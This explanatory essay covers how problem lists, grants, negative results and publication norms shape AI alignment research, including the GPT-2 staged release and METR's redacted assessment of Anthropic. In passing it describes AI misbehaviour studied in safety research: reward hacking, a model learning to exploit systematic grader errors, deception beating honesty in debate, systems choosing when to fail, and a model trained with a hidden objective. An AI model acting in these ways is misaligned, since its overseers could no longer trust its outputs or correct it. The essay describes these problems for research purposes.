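Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether the separation was a mistake. One asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would not fund research on the problems that a halt was supposed to give people time to solve. The economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* supports this objection, since a pause achieves little unless someone uses it to learn or build safeguards. Rob Bensinger, of the institute's communications staff, replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He wrote that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep paying for it, although he thought it good that the work existed.

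Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure but decided not to publish it after talking to the team. He came to think the researchers would do better in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own direction. He was helping them find a legal sponsor and expected that to work for most of them, but they had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Somebody else pointed out that funders who disliked the institute's politics might now support the research.

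Part of the institute's later public work, the theory of infra-Bayesianism, had already found supporters elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, said in its mid-2024 update that it was continuing research on the theory, including an attempt to apply it to the interpretation of quantum physics. Scholars in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had also extended it. ALTER was separating this work from its other activities and hoped that ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, would become a new funder of mathematical AI safety. These researchers did not need the institute's permission or money because the theory was already public, whereas nobody outside the institute could continue the 2017 programme, whose results were withheld.

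The institute has returned to offering problems to outsiders, in a different subject. Brewer and Barnett (2025) announced an eight-week fellowship with its technical governance team for early 2026, paying $1,200 a week. Fellows would spend the first week choosing from projects of limited scope. They would commit far less time than the people who built careers on the institute's 2014 agenda.

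## Problem lists, grants and negative results in alignment research

MIRI's fellowship offers people a choice of projects and pays them to work on one. Most attempts to redirect alignment researchers work in a similar way. A laboratory publishes a list of problems, a funder offers money for work on one, or a team reports that a popular method worked less well than it had hoped, and researchers decide for themselves whether to switch topics. These attempts meet little resistance because nobody has to stop their current work. Their effect is also hard to measure, because some of the researchers who switched would have done so anyway.

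### From the 2015 priorities to five concrete problems

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paired a list of research problems with grants early on. In January 2015 it published an open letter and a document on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and in July it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, out of nearly 300 applications.

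The institute also wrote a longer guide for applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It divided the technical work into four parts: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure that the specification is the right one), security (preventing manipulation by outsiders) and control (what people can do once they discover that they built the system wrong). The guide drew on MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda and on an Oxford workshop, part of MIRI's MIRIx programme, that had expanded the agenda. It also had long sections on unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The guide said that some of its questions would probably prove less useful than others, and it welcomed proposals on topics it did not list.

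*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) was much narrower and came with no funding. It dealt with accidents in machine learning systems, using a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't include avoiding vases (a negative side effect), or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). Its owner has no time to check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should experiment with new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). A student could build a small simulation of any of these problems and submit the result to an ordinary machine learning conference.

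*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits the 2016 list with turning philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda, and traces later work on AI control and interpretability back to it. This is a historical sketch and does not measure how closely later researchers followed the list. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives better, though still indirect, evidence. It reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and sorts them by the risk they address. The number of papers per year grew from 2016 onwards, and two topics on the 2016 list, unsafe exploration and changing distributions, were large enough to have their own categories.

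However, changing distributions was the second smallest of the eight categories. The largest was noise and outliers, which includes problems such as mislabelled training data. Researchers would probably have studied those problems without any safety agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of the growth since 2016 to the spread of deep learning, so the timing is weak evidence of the list's influence. Their sample may also be slightly biased towards the list, because they found some of the papers by following citations from eleven influential works, including the 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems*.

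Scalable oversight is still a main heading in the lists of problems that laboratories and funders issue, whereas safe exploration has largely dropped out of them. Exploration looked urgent in 2016 because robots and game-playing agents learn by trial and error. Language models then became the field's main focus, and people found the models' answers increasingly hard to check. The 2016 list seems to have given researchers lasting terms for the problems that stayed relevant as the technology changed.

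### Three offers from 2025

In 2025 a company, a philanthropic funder and a government institute each tried to draw researchers to problems they thought neglected.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked the members of its alignment team to describe open problems they considered important. It published the answers, sorted into five main topics and a miscellaneous group, as *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. The team called the result a "tasting menu". It was not working on many of these problems and did not offer to coordinate or support anyone who took them up. Outsiders can still learn from the list which results a leading developer thinks it could use, which they could not easily find out for themselves.

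One problem on Anthropic's list shows how precise such a list can be. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that human graders approve of. Call the graders' reward *R* and the reward a perfect grader would give *R*\*. Training can average out the graders' random mistakes, but if the mistakes are systematic, a capable model can learn to predict the difference, *R* − *R*\*, and give answers that look right to the graders even though it could have given better ones. Anthropic compares this to a clever student who learns what a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct. It suggests that researchers deliberately create this situation using a task for which they know *R*\*, so that they can measure whether a proposed remedy works.

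Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, offered grants for research on its list of problems. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants could range from credits for using a commercial model to starting capital for a new organisation. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, which announced the call, asked for only a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April 2025. A separate guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) described the 21 research areas, which ranged from tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour to "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". The funder encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety work in recent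 years.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the project's two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

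UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a slower and more thorough selection process than one based on a 300-word pitch. Applicants first described their problem in up to 500 words, their planned results in another 500 and their budget in 200. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final version, and funders could also score it by their own criteria. Successful teams are paid monthly in arrears after reporting on agreed milestones, so the institute keeps some influence over the work once it has begun.

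UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Of these, 101 reached the second stage and 60 won grants, or about one in thirteen. By then new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for an average of £450,000 per project.

In February 2026 the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of Alignment Project funding was planned for the summer. By August, UK AISI said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have had to find another funder. The institute cancelled no existing grants, unlike the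 American government when it used funding to pause certain virus research. But uncertainty about a second round still makes it riskier for researchers to move into a field.

| | Anthropic | Open Philanthropy | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers get | Ideas | Grants of almost any size | £50,000 to £1 million, computing resources and expert advice |
| Total money | None | About $40 million planned | £27 million awarded |
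| Scope | Five main topics and a miscellaneous group | 21 areas | Two questions, approached from several disciplines |
| Selection | None | Short expression of interest, then a proposal | Two stages: over 800 applications, 101 on the shortlist, 60 grants |
| Position in 2026 | No deadline | Closed to applications since April 2025 | First grants in February; no similar round likely this year |

### What it takes to move a scientist

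Money attracts applications, but it may not change what people work on, because applicants can describe their existing work in the funder's vocabulary. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how much funding changes scientists' research topics, using the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the agency, but it also issues calls that reserve money for a particular subject. Myers compared the text of these calls with scientists' previous research to estimate how far each scientist would have to shift topic. He then examined how that distance and the amount of money on offer affected who competed for the grants.

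He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. However, the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

A simplified calculation, using invented figures rather than Myers's estimates, shows how a small change of topic can become expensive. Suppose that 0.5% more scientists apply when a call offers 1% more money, and that about 2% fewer apply when its topic is 1% less similar to their existing work. Applications then respond four times as strongly to similarity as to money. If a funder changes the topic so that similarity falls by 10%, it has to multiply the grant by (1/0.9)⁴, or about 1.52, to get the same number of applicants. A grant of $300,000 has to rise to about $457,000. If similarity falls by 20%, the grant has to be 2.4 times as large.

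Myers's result may not hold for AI, and nobody appears to have repeated the study there. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and staff, while someone who studies language models can often keep the same software and computers. The commitments can also be small. In Anthropic's fellowship programme, one or two researchers spend four months on a project, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. AI methods also go out of date quickly, so researchers lose some of the value of their past work even if they don't change topic. But companies pay AI researchers far more than universities do, so a grant of a given size may tempt them less than it would a biologist.

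A funder can also make its problem easier for outside researchers to work on by restating it in the terms of their discipline. UK AISI did this systematically in the Alignment Project. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, it invited theorists to work out when a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it asked economists which incentives would lead strategic AI systems to behave well.

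The complexity theorists got a particularly well-defined problem. One proposal for supervising advanced AI is to have two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the honest side has the easier task. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the research agenda of the institute's own staff, describes theoretical results showing that in some versions of this debate honesty can be intractably harder than deception. Even if someone solves that problem, the usual theory of learning guarantees correct behaviour only in a fraction 1 − *ε* of cases. That guarantee assumes the remaining failures are random, but a sufficiently advanced system might choose when to fail. A theorist can start on either question without specialising in language models first.

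Two of the three grants that UK AISI gives as examples suggest that the approach worked, because they went to established researchers who applied with methods they already had. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, will apply the same tools to AI systems. They want to know, for instance, what happens when developers can decide what a system remembers and forgets, which is impossible with human employees. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a method for training neural networks that Silverstein had already developed with Bruno De Luca. Training normally ends in one of many possible solutions, and it is hard to predict which. The method reaches each solution with a known probability, which might let developers steer training away from undesirable ones. The third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit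 that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, so that grant did not bring anyone new into the field.

In Myers's terms, much of the change in direction was the funder's. This is a sensible use of money, but it means the number of newcomers overstates how much researchers changed direction.

### Redirection by negative result

A team can also influence its field by admitting that something did not work. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, did this with a method they had helped popularise.

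The method, called a sparse autoencoder, addresses a basic difficulty in reading a neural network. At each step, the network represents its input as a list of numbers, *x*, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list, *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from it. During training, researchers minimise

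‖*x* − (*Df* + *b*)‖² + *λ* × (a measure of how many entries of *f* are active),

where *D* and *b* are learned and *λ* sets how strongly they penalise extra active entries. If training goes well, many entries of *f* correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a city or an error in a piece of code. In 2024 Google DeepMind had released more than 400 trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which let people without large computers join the research.

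The team then checked whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Its report, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues (2025), compared autoencoder features with a linear probe. A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The probes did better in the crucial test, which used requests unlike those in the training data, even though features with a clear meaning should have had an advantage there. Training new autoencoders on conversations closed about half of the gap.

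Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but keep the method as one tool among others. They doubted that it would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in it, though they did not think it was useless or that everyone should abandon it. The report had unusual weight because the team had good reasons to defend the method. Navaie lists weak rewards for negative results among the failings of mainstream AI research, and a student with no other results from two years of work would have found this report much harder to write than an established team did.

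Other studies from early 2025 had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Google DeepMind report, tested probes built on autoencoder features in conditions that might favour them, such as scarce or badly labelled data, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. *AxBench*, a comparison by Wu and colleagues of ways to change a model's behaviour, found that giving the model instructions worked better than using autoencoder features.

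Defenders replied that these were the wrong tests. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng and colleagues accepted the negative results but argued that they all concerned concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. Someone who already has examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them, whereas an autoencoder is useful when nobody knows what to look for. An experiment at Anthropic supports this argument. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, but the teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result does not show that the autoencoders were necessary.

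Anthropic also continued with related techniques. Within days of the Google DeepMind report, it published studies that used a variant of the method to trace how a model reaches an answer, for example when it plans a rhyme in advance. Although its own staff had moved to other work, Google DeepMind released new autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025 for researchers still using the method.

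This seems a reasonable way for a field to divide its effort after a disappointing result. The report showed that probes were better for one kind of task and left open whether autoencoders were better for another. Anyone who disagreed with the team's conclusion could repeat the tests. Open Philanthropy's call, which listed both "finding feature representations" and "activation monitoring" among its areas, was still open when the team announced the result, so applicants had about three weeks to reconsider which to choose. Anthropic had already recommended probes for monitoring, as a less ambitious alternative to understanding a model's reasoning. It had also warned that a probe trained on artificial examples of bad behaviour might miss real cases.

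### Do a few funders and forums narrow the field?

The Google DeepMind team's suspicion that too many people had made the same bet resembles a broader criticism of AI safety. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, long-term thinking and existential risk have formed a single community, which decides internally what counts as knowledge about AI risk. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions, all of which reinforce one another. A student may read about a problem on a forum, get advice from a career service to work on it, and apply to a funder whose staff read the same forum. If the assumptions they share are wrong, few of the people involved are likely to notice.

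Anthropic published a list of problems, contributes to the Alignment Project and runs its own fellowship. The project ideas it offered fellows in late 2025 and early 2026 came from researchers at Anthropic, the UK institute and Redwood Research. Redwood's chief executive sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Bengio, whose non-profit received one of the grants. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the institute has a separate panel assess applications. But a researcher whose idea does not appeal to these organisations has few other places to take it.

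AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own groups. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed work on topics such as deceptive models and loss of control as safety, and work on bias, accountability and other present harms as ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Connections between the groups depended on very few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one group rose to 90.7%.

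They identify two arguments that divide the groups. Critics on the ethics side say that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI already harms. Critics on the safety side say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The 2015 guide had covered unemployment and privacy as well as the control of advanced systems, but the 2016 list concentrated on what machine learning researchers could test and left out most of the social questions.

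The 83.1% figure may overstate the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both groups. The study also does not show that funders caused the division, because people trained in computer science and people trained in law or sociology might work apart whoever funded them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer one reply to the charge of narrowness. They found that the 383 papers in their review dealt with a wide range of practical problems, and that only a few concerned existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering, and is much older and more varied than its public image. This is a good answer to anyone who equates the whole field with one community, but it does not really answer Ahmed and colleagues, because the review left out the forums and most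 unpublished papers, where that community does much of its work.

Funders can reply that they are trying to widen the field, though their efforts bring in new methods more readily than new aims. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* states that it deliberately concentrates on areas that the safety community "currently underrates". The project's applicants came from 42 countries, although its grants went to only eight. Open Philanthropy's call covered 21 areas and invited newcomers. But an economist who wins a grant still works on the funder's question, and someone who thinks it is the wrong question has no category to apply under.

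A concentrated field has some advantages. Researchers who work on the same problems can compare results, and the negative findings about autoencoders were useful partly because so many teams had worked on the method. The harm from concentration depends on whether the funders choose well.

### How well can anyone judge a proposal?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the first direct evidence on this. Baig and her colleagues wanted to know whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, so they had to find out how well experienced people could. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers read each proposal and scored it from 1 to 5. They then discussed their scores in pairs and could change them.

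Before these discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, which is hardly more than chance. Suppose that one of the two really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. They then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Setting this to 0.53 gives a *q* of about 0.62, which is the chance that a single reviewer would pick the better proposal. A majority of three reviewers would pick it 68% of the time. If the reviewers' errors are correlated, their real accuracy could be lower.

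Discussion did not help in general. Agreement afterwards was 49% across all judgments. When Baig and colleagues counted only the judgments of researchers who said after the discussion that they felt strongly confident, agreement rose to 68%, but these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. When they also required the scores to differ by at least two points, agreement reached 83%, though on fewer than twenty comparisons. Researchers can apparently recognise a clear difference in quality and know when they have done so, but a funder also has to decide about proposals whose quality differs less clearly.

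Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A careful funder can correct such mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work on future models, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. More reading time will not settle these differences. They are also a reason to have several funders with different views, since a proposal that one panel narrowly rejects might do well with another.

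The study probably makes reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. An AI model had written all the proposals and automatic grading had removed the weak ones, so the rest may have been unusually similar in quality. Researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. One reader objected in the LessWrong comments on *TASTE* that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The Alignment Project gave its shortlisted applicants four weeks with an expert, which should prevent most misreadings. Its first stage was closer to the study's conditions, with one week scheduled between the deadline and the results, and about seven in eight applications went no further.

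The models did worse than the people. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference, and estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were close to chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% when set to low effort.

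All these figures measure agreement with researchers' preferences, not which projects would have succeeded, and a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring success. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approach.

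Experts who reviewed a selection without knowing who had written what rated the AI proposals below the published papers, most of all on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so they did not think the models had found the good, overlooked ideas that a critic of monoculture would hope for. The experts belonged to the communities whose habits were in question, so they may have undervalued unfamiliar ideas. To find out, someone would have to carry out the projects that reviewers rejected.

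## GPT-2 and the attempt to set publication norms for AI

Problem lists and grants influence which projects researchers start. In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, tried to influence whether and how they publish the results. It withheld the most capable version of its model GPT-2, which could continue a piece of English text for several paragraphs, because it feared misuse. AI researchers normally published such models, and OpenAI hoped its example would encourage them to weigh the risks first.

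OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it, having found little sign of misuse. By then several groups had followed its example in limiting what they released, though two students had not. By 2026 leading laboratories were withholding much more than OpenAI had in 2019, for commercial reasons as well as for safety.

### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, reported that getting a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam.

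OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but not the training data, the training code or the weights of the largest version. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further.

OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and was not sure it was right. It argued that AI researchers would eventually need publication norms, as biologists and computer security specialists already did, and offered GPT-2 as a case study. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. This argument did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. Jack Clark, one of the authors, had seen MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default as a similar source of evidence.

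In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release". It would publish a family of models gradually and look for harm between releases. Larger models generally write more coherent text, so OpenAI could study a smaller model before deciding whether to release the next.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
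| May | 355 million | Samples written by all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

### Evidence on misuse

OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers while withholding them from the public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes partnerships with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection.

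Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples. In a follow-up study with automated selection, readers gave text from the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Many readers who noticed factual errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

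OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the last one. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before, a series of small steps can end with a model that nobody would have agreed to release at the start.

The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was feasible. They trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each resulting model could write propaganda for its ideology.

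Synthetic text was also difficult to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95% of the time, which is too low for a social media platform to rely on. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If 1% of a million posts are synthetic, and a detector classifies 95% of both synthetic and human posts correctly, it catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

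Middlebury found that an existing detector missed most of the text from the retrained models but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. This suggested a partial solution, because if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have reason to suspect the whole network.

OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no code or working plans, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the February announcement, which would make OpenAI's warning an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

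The people in those forums showed little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The lack of visible misuse is therefore evidence mainly about the people who were least able to misuse GPT-2.

### Did others follow?

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face decided not to publish its large version. AI21 Labs released a text generator only in a size equivalent to models already public. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI chose to release Grover, a model they had built to study fake news by generating it, in stages.

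This is fairly good evidence that a laboratory can influence others by example, at least for a few months and among people who talk to one another. But OpenAI collected the evidence itself, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they mostly could not find out how other replication attempts were going.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replication of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released theirs later in August, partly to show that a malicious person could do the same. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because their release undid the effect of Leahy's decision not to publish.

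Other groups released larger language models that autumn, so by November the delay offered very little protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Critics had objected to the demonstration from the start. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they posed dangers but argued that researchers needed open access to guard against them. Gokaslan thought the delay was too long and pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw.

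Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, who built Grover, argued more specifically that releasing generators would help people defend against them, because their largest model could recognise text from models of its own type with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. OpenAI built its best detector from RoBERTa, a model that analyses text and is poorly suited to writing it, and this detector worked better than one built from a version of GPT-2 of the same size. If that holds generally, a laboratory can publish a good detector without publishing the generator, although an attacker can still use the detector to practise evading it.

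Outsiders also lost access to the model. The four partners got it only after long negotiations over legal terms, and anyone else had to wait or pay to train a similar one. OpenAI recognised that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power, and that each new partner increased the risk of a leak. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

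The best defence of OpenAI is that it could practise on a model whose release did little harm. A laboratory that waits for a clearly dangerous model has to invent a procedure, find partners and draft contracts while others are catching up. However, a warning that turns out to be exaggerated may make people less willing to listen to the next one.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and its critics borrowed an argument from the same field, that secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that these ideas fit software much better than AI.

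"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a framework for judging when publishing a result helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Defenders gain only if they did not already have the knowledge, an effective defence exists, and it can be put in place at a reasonable cost. These conditions vary between fields, so the balance depends on the field.

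Software meets these conditions unusually well. Flaws are common and relatively easy to find, so attackers will often discover them without help. The developer can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Once the developer has had time to prepare, disclosing the flaw publicly tends to improve security.

In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, but publishing flaws was normal practice in computer security.

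Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be as hard to fix as the locks, or harder. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice, which no update can remove. Software might detect artificial speech, but using it everywhere could mean monitoring private calls and interrupting genuine ones. In the GPT-2 debate, some people proposed warning the public to distrust what it read, but this could also lead readers to distrust true information.

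The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves. A new idea therefore helps strong research groups, code helps less skilled programmers, and trained weights help anyone who cannot afford the training. Consistent with this, OpenAI concluded that the staged release of GPT-2 mainly affected attackers of low and moderate ability. Gokaslan and Cohen had shown that two computer science students could reproduce the model, but a typical spammer has less expertise.

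Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, but it is less useful to a researcher who already knows that others will ignore the norm, because withholding a result then achieves little.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not measure how often, and they left out how openness benefits science and the economy. The GPT-2 experience also leaves the question open. The model's harmlessness may mean that the danger was exaggerated, or only that this model was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker.

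### From an example to written rules

OpenAI needed other organisations to turn its example into a norm. In March 2019 it discussed publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The two began a joint project in June.

The Partnership published its recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and research leaders to review those consequences early in a project and praise staff who identified problems. It suggested that conferences and journals consider such consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. The Partnership had no power to enforce these recommendations. Early review was probably the most useful of them, and Esvelt had already recommended it to biologists.

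A conference has more power to set publication norms, because researchers need it to accept their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and consequences for society. Researchers who foresaw no such consequences could say so, which made the rule easy to follow without much thought. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues later collected that year's statements and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open deliberation.

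In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist for researchers to complete. The 2020 statements record what researchers were willing to write about finished work, so they cannot show whether the rule led anyone to choose a safer project or withhold a result. OpenAI had hoped to influence those decisions.

### What laboratories withhold in 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. It later published less, but partly because of competition. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

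The two motives are hard to separate because they often support the same decision. A company that keeps a model's weights and offers access through its own website can block abusive users and charge the others. But it can lose this control if the weights leak. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, described a later case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

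The safety reason for withholding research is sometimes clear, as with the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 and kept confidential. It is much less clear when a company withholds evidence about its own progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

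The published evidence supports the conclusion only loosely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on benchmark scores. Other analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could believe that the rate of progress had barely changed or had almost tripled. METR's staff had also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and seen estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts that they could not describe publicly. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

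According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Both versions fit the same data, but the public one sounds more reassuring.

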